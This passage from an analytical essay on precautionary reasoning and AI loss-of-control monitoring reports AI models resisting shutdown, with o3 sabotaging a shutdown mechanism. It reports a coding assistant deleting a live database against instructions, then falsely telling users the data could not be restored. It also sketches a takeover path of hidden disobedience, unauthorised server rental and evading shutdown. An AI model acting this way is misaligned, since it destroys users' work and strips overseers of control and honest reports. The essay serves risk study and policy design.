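*The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.* This is the hardest condition for a halt to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with today's technology, but someone with a disease that AI might help to cure would not be. Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Few people seem to apply this to AI. Stefánsson observes that most people who know about the warnings still endorse AI research because of promised benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

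*The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.* Extinction is clearly unacceptable. But the cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a halt that only some countries observed would not do so.

*The threat is realistic.* According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this requirement. A realistic threat need not be probable. David Resnik, who defends a different version of the principle, asks only for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as analogies with known cases, and allows that a plausible threat may be almost certain not to happen. There is evidence for the early steps towards loss of control of AI, such as models that deceive their testers, but little for the later ones. The threat from AI therefore meets a standard of plausibility more easily than one of probability.

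Gardiner thinks his rule matches common intuitions about when to be careful, for instance when buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that a few practices from navigation match these intuitions better, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong.

### A cautious rule that advises against monitoring

Maximin has an odd consequence for monitoring, which an example of Hansson's in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain. A lake seems to be dying, and people could add iron acetate to it. Some scientists think this would save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The lake's death has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water has a value of −5. If people add the chemical, the worst result is a dead lake and harmed animals,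 or −17. If they do nothing, the worst result is −12, so under maximin they should do nothing.

A monitoring programme resembles the iron acetate. Take the earlier example of a $200 million programme and a $10 trillion catastrophe, and suppose for simplicity that a useful warning would avert the whole loss. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| | A catastrophe is coming and a warning would avert it | No catastrophe is coming | A catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does |
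|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | −0.2 | −0.2 | −10,000.2 |
| Do not monitor | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. The worst case with monitoring is a catastrophe plus a wasted budget, and the worst case without it is the catastrophe alone, so maximin favors not monitoring. Gardiner's conditions avoid this bad result, but only by making maximin inapplicable, since neither monitoring nor doing nothing guarantees an acceptable minimum.

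Another rule, minimax regret, does better. Under this rule, we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is $0.2 billion with monitoring and $9,999.8 billion without it, so following the rule means monitoring.

But minimax regret ignores probabilities too. If a measure costs c and could avert a loss of L, the largest regret is c for taking it and L − c for not taking it. The rule therefore favours any measure that costs less than half of L. Someone maximising expected value would make the same choice if they thought the measure had a 50% chance of averting the loss. On the figures in the table, both a $200 million programme and a $4 trillion one would pass the minimax regret test, however unlikely the catastrophe.

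### Does maximin support regulating AI?

Under the precautionary principle, Tokson argues, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. He thinks this favours meaningful regulation of AI over a flexible wait-and-see approach. As a small first step, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

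Strict maximin does not support a bill like that. If the bill made extinction less likely but still possible, the worst case would be the same with it as without it. Tokson seems to rely on a different rule, that people should make a catastrophe less likely when they can. The rule is sensible, but it needs a standard for how much they should give up to do so. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the lost benefits of innovation outweigh the harms, even though both are uncertain. Policymakers who make that estimate are doing a rough cost-benefit analysis.

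A permanent worldwide halt might remove the catastrophe, but it also has worst cases. A pandemic that AI could have cured might kill everyone. Governments might go to war over enforcing the halt, or a secret project might continue with fewer safeguards than the companies use now. If all of these could end in extinction, the worst case is the same with or without the halt, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

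A supporter of the halt could reply that these stories are less realistic than an AI takeover. That may be right, but it is an argument about which danger is more plausible, as in Hansson's test of alternative effects. Maximin does not help settle that question.

Opponents of regulation appeal to the innovation principle, under which officials should consider how a measure would affect innovation. The principle draws attention to harms that officials can overlook when they focus on precaution. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that interest groups in the debate over AI advocate both principles.

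### The paralysis objection

The problem with a halt is an example of a more general objection. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing" because every option, including regulation and doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids them all.

Ahteensuu quotes one of Sunstein's later examples. In 2002 Zambia refused thousands of tons of donated American corn because some of it was probably genetically modified, a decision Sunstein attributes to precautionary thinking. In what it called a conservative scenario, the World Health Organization predicted that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn.

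Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They can picture a hostile machine much more easily than someone dying in 2040 because nobody invented a drug. The same biases could also make people too relaxed about AI, because they can vividly imagine losing a product they use every day but have no precedent for human extinction to remember.

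Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the principle, answers with a consistency requirement: the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Suppose a campaigner says that any scientifically plausible route to extinction is a sufficient reason to act, and uses this to justify halting AI. If there is a scientifically plausible route from the halt to extinction, the campaigner's rule also forbids the halt. The campaigner then has to demand stronger evidence, so that only one of the dangers qualifies, or propose a milder measure.

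What Steel calls proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Efficiency means preferring, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, those with fewer harmful side effects. Ahteensuu similarly suggests that a precaution should not itself plausibly impose an unacceptable risk.

These replies avoid paralysis by weakening the principle. Monitoring still satisfies the weaker version. A leaked test result could help an attacker, but developers can reduce that danger by keeping the details confidential. A worldwide halt satisfies the weaker version only if its supporters have better evidence of catastrophe from AI than its opponents have of catastrophe from the halt.

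Sunstein himself accepts precaution in some cases. His 2005 book *Laws of Fear* describes maximin as appealing when outcomes are extremely bad and nobody can assign probabilities to them. In *Maximin* (2020), he says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he names AI as a problem that might involve unknown probabilities.

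### Small risks that add up

Most defenders of the precautionary principle accept that a large enough benefit can justify a small increase in the risk of catastrophe, because otherwise the principle would forbid almost everything. They therefore need to specify which risks are small enough to overlook. They can overlook small *differences* in risk between two options, or any risk below a fixed *threshold*. Stefánsson proves that either choice conflicts with a condition that he thinks any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. His proofs require only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another, not numerical probabilities.

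Suppose a company releases 100 models, one after another. Each is slightly more likely than the last to cause a catastrophe, but brings enough new benefits to be at least as good overall. A rule that overlooks small differences would ignore each increase in risk.

Preferences are supposed to be transitive, so if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. After 99 such steps, the last model is at least as good as the first. But the total difference in risk is large enough for the rule to count, so under the rule the first model is better than the last, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

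Anthropic judged that the risk from Claude Mythos Preview was very low but higher than before. A company could reach the same verdict on many models in a row and end up with one far more dangerous than its first.

A rule with a fixed threshold avoids that contradiction, because at some point a model crosses the threshold. But it breaks a different condition, which Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if one option is at least as good as another in every separate part, and the parts do not affect each other, then that option should be at least as good overall. Suppose ten companies each want to release a model, and each release is beneficial and has a risk just below the threshold. A regulator who considers the releases one at a time will approve all ten, but a regulator who considers them together would have to reject the set, because the combined risk is above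 the threshold. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess together every model that anyone will ever submit, which is impossible. The rule that overlooks small differences has this problem too.

Several versions of the principle escape these results:

- Rules about what to believe, how to set up a decision or which decision rule to use, because the proofs concern only rules for choosing between policies.
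- Absolutist rules, which never accept a greater risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Stefánsson finds these too implausible to deserve serious discussion, and they would rule out much AI research.
- Rules for complete ignorance, when nobody can say even which option is more likely to end in catastrophe. AI is not usually like this, since most people would agree that a model that resists being shut down is more dangerous than an otherwise identical one that does not.

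The proofs also don't apply to the Rio wording, because it removes an excuse for delay without ranking the options. Steel instead accepts the proofs and uses them to identify which standard conditions a defender of the principle has to reject.

Expected-value reasoning meets both conditions because it adds up small risks instead of overlooking them, but it needs probabilities that people cannot agree on. Monitoring partly helps with this problem. If evaluators compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor, and track the combined risk from all companies, they can at least notice when many small increases have become a large one.

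### Thresholds that nobody can apply

A threshold is also useless if nobody can tell which side of it a case falls on. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, makes this objection to precautionary rules for AI systems that might be able to suffer. Under such a rule, people should take inexpensive measures to protect any system whose probability of being sentient is above a certain level. McClelland argues that the margin of error in these probabilities is too large for anyone to apply the rule with confidence. He doubts that research will reduce it much, because consciousness is very hard to study scientifically.

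A threshold for catastrophe has the same problem if it lies within the range of serious estimates. Suppose a government promised to restrict AI if the chance of extinction by 2100 was above 1%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance at 0.38% and its AI experts at 3%, so the government would not know whether to act. If the threshold for monitoring were one in a million, both estimates would be far above it, and the disagreement would not affect the decision. Because monitoring is cheap, it can have a low threshold, so a threshold is more useful for monitoring than for restriction.

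Uncertainty about catastrophe is also more open to research. McClelland suggests asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, rather than whether it is conscious. If it has no such states, it cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, we can conclude that sharks do not experience colour, even without knowing whether they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart.

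The same approach can rule out some catastrophes. In RAND's analysis, an AI could not cause extinction unless it could keep operating without human maintainers. If engineers can show that a system would soon fail without human maintenance, they can rule it out as a direct extinction threat without knowing its goals.

The approach is less useful for showing that a system *is* dangerous. McClelland finds that once an AI probably has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, we again have to ask whether it is conscious. Likewise, once a system could survive without people, we have to ask whether it would harm them. McClelland proposes not creating AI with the relevant states, and says critics must show that progress in AI requires them. Avoiding AI with dangerous abilities would mean giving up much more, because planning far ahead and working without supervision also make AI agents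 useful.

### The EU's Code of Practice

European officials have already applied the principle to advanced AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that on 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

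The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, including the recitals that explain the thinking behind the rules. In one recital, the companies that sign recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. When they identify the large-scale risks that the Act calls systemic, they should therefore take into account how quickly people are adopting AI models and where research is heading. The principle affects which dangers companies look for, but the recital does not require them to stop developing anything.

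The code's commitments are more demanding, although they do not mention the principle. Companies agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to allow a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They must also justify that judgement in detail to the EU's AI Office. This resembles the Wingspread burden of proof, except that the companies define what counts as acceptable. Another recital says the scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

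In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting also warned that the AI Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to look ahead, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### Where the two kinds of reasoning part

Expected-value and precautionary reasoning largely agree about cheap measures and disagree about expensive ones:

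| Measure | Expected value | Rio | Wingspread | Maximin under Gardiner's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes, if the risk is above the break-even probability | Yes, if cost-effective, without waiting for proof | Yes, and developers must supply evidence of safety | No verdict, because catastrophe remains possible |
| Preparation | Yes, if it averts enough of the loss | Yes, if cost-effective, without waiting for proof | Yes | Only if it guarantees an acceptable worst case |
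| Restriction | Only if it averts more expected harm than it causes | Only if cost-effective | Yes, until developers meet the burden of proof | Only if it removes the catastrophe and its own worst case is acceptable |

The Rio Declaration's wording of the principle stays close to expected-value reasoning because it recommends only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions depart further from that reasoning because they give less weight to how improbable the harm is and to what people lose by preventing it.

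The more a precaution costs, the more money following the stronger rule can waste. The earlier restriction costs $100 billion a year and averts half of a $10 trillion loss. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, it averts an expected $25 billion, for a net cost of $75 billion a year. If the same restriction cost $1 trillion a year, its net cost would be $975 billion. A strict reading of the Wingspread rule would support it in either case until developers showed that their models were safe. For a $200 million monitoring programme, following the rule could waste at most $200 million a year, plus the cost of responding to false alarms.

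## What can be watched before an event that has never happened?

Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an advanced AI system, so there is no record of which signs come first. Designers of a monitoring programme have to start from a description of how it could happen. They look for steps essential to that path and choose an indicator for each, something observable whose change would make the outcome more or less likely. They then set a trigger, a level of the indicator at which a named person or organisation must take a stated action.

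Suppose an AI agent becomes able to work for weeks without help, starts breaking its instructions and hiding this, acquires money and computing power, and finally keeps running when people try to shut it down. A plan for monitoring that path might look like this, with invented triggers:

| Step | Indicator | Trigger | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can work for weeks without help | Length of task that it completes half the time | 160 hours, about a month's work | The developer tests whether it can copy itself to outside servers |
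| It breaks its instructions and hides this | Confirmed cases of concealment in real use | Two cases in one model within 90 days | The developer withdraws it from unsupervised work and tells a regulator |
| It acquires money and computing power | Attempts to rent servers without permission | One successful attempt | The cloud company closes the account and tells the government |
| People cannot shut it down | Results of regular shutdown drills | One failed drill | The business using the agent stops until it passes |

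Without the last column, everybody could see the measurements and nobody would have to respond to them.

RAND's four capabilities are good indicators because a catastrophe that requires them can't happen while any of them is missing. But there may be other ways for a catastrophe to happen. People might hand over authority voluntarily, and then no AI agent would have to hide anything or resist a shutdown. It therefore helps to watch for steps that many scenarios share, such as the loss of any practical way to return to human decision-making.

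An indicator also has to look different when the danger is real. Suppose someone puts the chance of eventual loss of control at 1%. If concealment would show up in 80% of the cases that end that way and 20% of the cases that don't, finding it should raise their estimate to about 4%. If it would show up in 60% of the other cases, the estimate should rise only to about 1.3%. Researchers can't measure the 80% for an event that has never happened, but they can measure how often a sign appears in systems that have done no lasting harm.

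### Where the method comes from

Intelligence agencies developed a version of this method, called indications and warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces its American form to the years after the Second World War, when analysts wanted to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment. No country had ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so the analysts could not learn the signs from past attacks, but they could work out what an enemy would have to do beforehand. This is harder for AI, because an army knows roughly what another army needs, while researchers still disagree about which steps would lead to loss of control.

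*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches. Under "predict-then-act", officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Under "monitor-and-adapt", which is used by planners who face deep uncertainty, they choose measures that would help in many possible futures and agree on signposts that will make them revisit the plan. They can do this without first agreeing on a probability. This second approach has influenced Dutch flood protection and US defence planning.

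AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, which call for a safeguard if a model has a dangerous capability. The company decides in advance who will act and how, without predicting when they will need to. Anthropic was following such a commitment when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. According to Mengesha and colleagues, however, published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company that slows down alone also puts itself at a disadvantage, and under Anthropic's rewritten policy, any slowdown depends on whether its rivals take measures that others can verify.

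### Seven indicators of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They drew up their framework after four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025. It has seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues aims that its operators did not intend while appearing to cooperate.
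- **Manipulation:** it finds and exploits vulnerable users or situations where oversight is weak.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong aim, which looked like the right one in training. A chatbot trained to earn high satisfaction ratings might learn to agree with everybody.
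- **Drift:** its safe behaviour gradually deteriorates over successive rounds of use and updating.

The framework distinguishes an *indicator*, a behaviour that could in theory signal progress towards loss of control, from an *indication*, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Resisting shutdown is an indicator. A Palisade Research experiment provided an indication when OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in every model.

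Some warning signs come from real use. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, even though its operators had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming.

Other indications are weaker. Researchers found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, which the framework classifies as goal misgeneralisation. But people write insecure code too, and the paper gives no human figure for comparison. Such flaws could be common even if AI were perfectly controllable, so they are weak evidence of loss of control.

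### Warning levels

The framework also has six warning levels, modelled on systems such as the UK's terrorism threat levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
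| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures fail and the harm is large in scale |

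Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world is at. Their evidence excludes levels 0 and 1, since it includes incidents in real use. Beyond that, the criteria point to different levels. The deleted database involved at least two indicators in one system, which is enough for level 3. It also met three of the four conditions in the first part of level 4: three indicators, concealment, and measurable harm. The unmet condition is that incidents be widespread, and the wording does not make clear whether all four must hold. If any one is enough, the loss of that database put the world at level 4, one level below an emergency.

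Rewriting the criteria could fix this. A harder problem is that the levels don't yet work as triggers, because the framework doesn't assign anyone a particular action at each level. It leaves methods for reducing the risk to promised later publications. According to the framework, the systems may already be in large-scale use by level 4, and AI may act too quickly for people to contain it. Triggers would therefore be most useful at levels 2 and 3, but the meaning of an incident is also easiest to dispute at those levels.

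### Is a 5% chance enough?

In the same paper, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. They do not derive the figure or say what period it covers. A 5% chance next year would justify drastic measures, but a 5% chance by 2100 is only about 0.07% a year. That is just enough to justify the monitoring programme in the earlier break-even example, and far below the 2% a year that the restriction needed. Whether 5% is enough therefore also depends on whether making loss of control a priority means monitoring for it or restricting an industry.

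The 5% figure could even weaken the case for monitoring. In the 2022 tournament, both groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 were below 5%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, but an official who treated 5% as the minimum for monitoring could cite either group as a reason to do nothing. The paper's better argument is that an agreed framework for warning would be useful whatever the probability. That goes slightly too far, since a truly negligible risk isn't worth monitoring, but cheap monitoring can be worthwhile at probabilities far below 5%.

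### What would change forecasters' minds?

One way to choose indicators is to ask people who disagree what evidence would shift their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that was mostly an attempt to do this. Over eight weeks, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

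The study measured a question's value by how far the answer should be expected to move a person's estimate. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

but either answer would teach them something. By the study's measure, a question like this is worth 5–10% as much as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question that good. Unlike the value of information to a decision-maker, this measures changes in belief, not in what anybody does.

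The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

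That question cannot be answered "no" until 2030. Palisade's experiments with o3 are relevant, but they tested only resistance to shutdown, in an artificial setting, and a "yes" requires all three abilities.

Most of the other strong cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' questions were more about lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities are often discussed, but they were weak cruxes.

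Evidence from this decade would settle so little partly because the groups expected events at very different times. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

Indicators may be more useful for coordinating action than for producing agreement. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If that sceptic and someone who thinks the risk is higher both accept that self-copying models require a certain safeguard, they can set that trigger now even if they still disagree about the probability.

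### METR's time horizons

The best-known indicator of AI progress is probably METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time human experts need for tasks that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. To calculate it, researchers time people on a large set of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, not the length of time the model itself works.

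In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, called their time horizon, is useful evidence about one step towards loss of control, because a system that escaped human control would have to carry out long plans without help. If horizons stopped growing, that step would look further away. But a long horizon does not show that a model would disobey anyone or that people would be unable to stop it.

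The tasks are also easier to grade than much real work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system planning a takeover would presumably need good judgement where there is no answer key, so the 27-hour figure may overstate how close models are to being able to plan one.

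The time horizons themselves are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction was possible.

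These errors matter if somebody uses the horizon as a trigger for action. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the trigger date by a little over four months. A government that promised to act when horizons reached 160 hours might act four months too early or too late, even if the trend were steady.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

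### How much research OpenAI's agents can do alone

A more direct way to see what AI can do in real work is to look inside a company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures:

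| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A rising share suggests that AI is taking over more of the work of building AI, which could leave people less time to respond to any other warning. The share does not measure how much faster research as a whole is going, because people may still slow the remaining work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said in September that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such measures.

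The share also depends on which tasks researchers give to the agents. If researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the share will understate the improvement. If they learn to keep tasks that don't suit the agents for themselves, the share will overstate the improvement. A trigger based on the share would therefore need a fixed sample of tasks.

The September report says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release systems. For loss of control, it is more useful to watch who makes these decisions than to watch the share of tasks that agents do. An agent that completes every task it receives can still be under human control, but if agents also chose the tasks and approved the results, human control would depend on whether anyone could still overrule them.

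OpenAI's figures are much lower than METR's. Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while METR's 50% horizon reaches 27 hours. The gap is wider at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data, with OpenAI's internal horizon. The first is 133 times as long, which puts OpenAI's at about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark tasks being too neat, since they exclude much of what makes real work difficult. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam also discusses. A rule that applied to "models with a horizon of one day" would have to specify which set of tasks the horizon was measured on.

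Both indicators measure what AI can do, and the 2023 forecasters mostly found AI capabilities unpersuasive as evidence about catastrophe. The indicators are better for estimating how much time is left to prepare than for finding out whether the danger is real.

### Who does the watching?

OpenAI chose what to measure about itself and what to publish. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the companies for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America, METR suggested that AI might have made progress twice as fast. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

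Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. A government with a legal right to inspect the evidence could check it without giving it to competitors, if officials regard the danger as their responsibility.

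### What a national risk register leaves out

The UK ranks threats in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is the basis for the public National Risk Register. Mengesha and colleagues say the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Their sources for this are from 2018 and 2021, so the government may have changed the limits since.

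The likelihood floor would not necessarily exclude extinction by AI, since the tournament superforecasters' yearly estimate is about five times the floor and the experts' is about 40 times. The two-year horizon is more of an obstacle. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible before 2035 but has a 10% chance by 2050 would have to report a two-year probability of zero. The danger would enter the assessment only when it was less than two years away, which might be too late to build the staff or legal powers needed to deal with it.

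The register needs some screening, because officials could otherwise fill it with anything that is merely possible. But a short horizon is a poor way to screen threats that take a long time to prepare for. The assessment also requires an estimate of likelihood, which AI experts cannot agree on. And it treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than as a possible cause of sudden crises.

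Ranking a risk highly doesn't guarantee good preparation for it. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

### Planning by capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of asking which crisis is most likely. For example, officials can work out who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented servers, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to have the servers switched off. They can do this without knowing how likely the event is.

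The proposal has three stages:

1. Collect varied scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, the planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each combination.
2. Rate each government capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects.
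3. Choose a decision rule, such as favouring whatever helps in the most scenarios, and see which capabilities come out on top.

The team identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. They judged that 12 of the 13 would generally require governments to prepare in advance. Existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises than when people had lost control of an AI.

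In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one could make the whole response fail. If a government had a 90% chance of having each capability ready, and these chances were independent, it would have a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system.

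These results are only a demonstration. The team rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they treat the rankings as tentative. The choice of scenarios can also determine the results. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios that the US government once used were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Leaving out probabilities does not remove this problem, because a type of crisis still gets more weight if it appears in more scenarios.

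The method also has no triggers. It can show that a government needs the power to shut down servers, but not when to fund a team ready to use that power, so it complements indicators but does not replace them. Its most practical recommendation is to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis now. That would establish who should act when a trigger is met, which warning levels do not specify.

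### Duties to report incidents

Governments are starting to require companies to report AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Mengesha and colleagues say it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to until then. Article 55 separately requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

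California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, as enacted gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Such deception is one of the think tank's indicators, so California developers are now legally required to report something the think tank proposed watching for. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gave developers 72 hours to report incidents as signed by the governor.

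These laws require a report, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that each law assumes the recipient can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If an emergency office learns within a day that a model is running on rented servers, it still needs somebody who can find the servers and has the authority to switch them off.

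## How can monitoring fail?

A duty to report warning signs is useful only if people notice the signs and interpret them correctly. Both are difficult when the danger is rare, because even a good indicator will then produce mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a real precursor of loss of control, such as a model secretly acquiring computing power, is present in one year in 1,000. An indicator detects it in 90% of those years and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. Over 100,000 such years, the average results would be:

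| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No precursor | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

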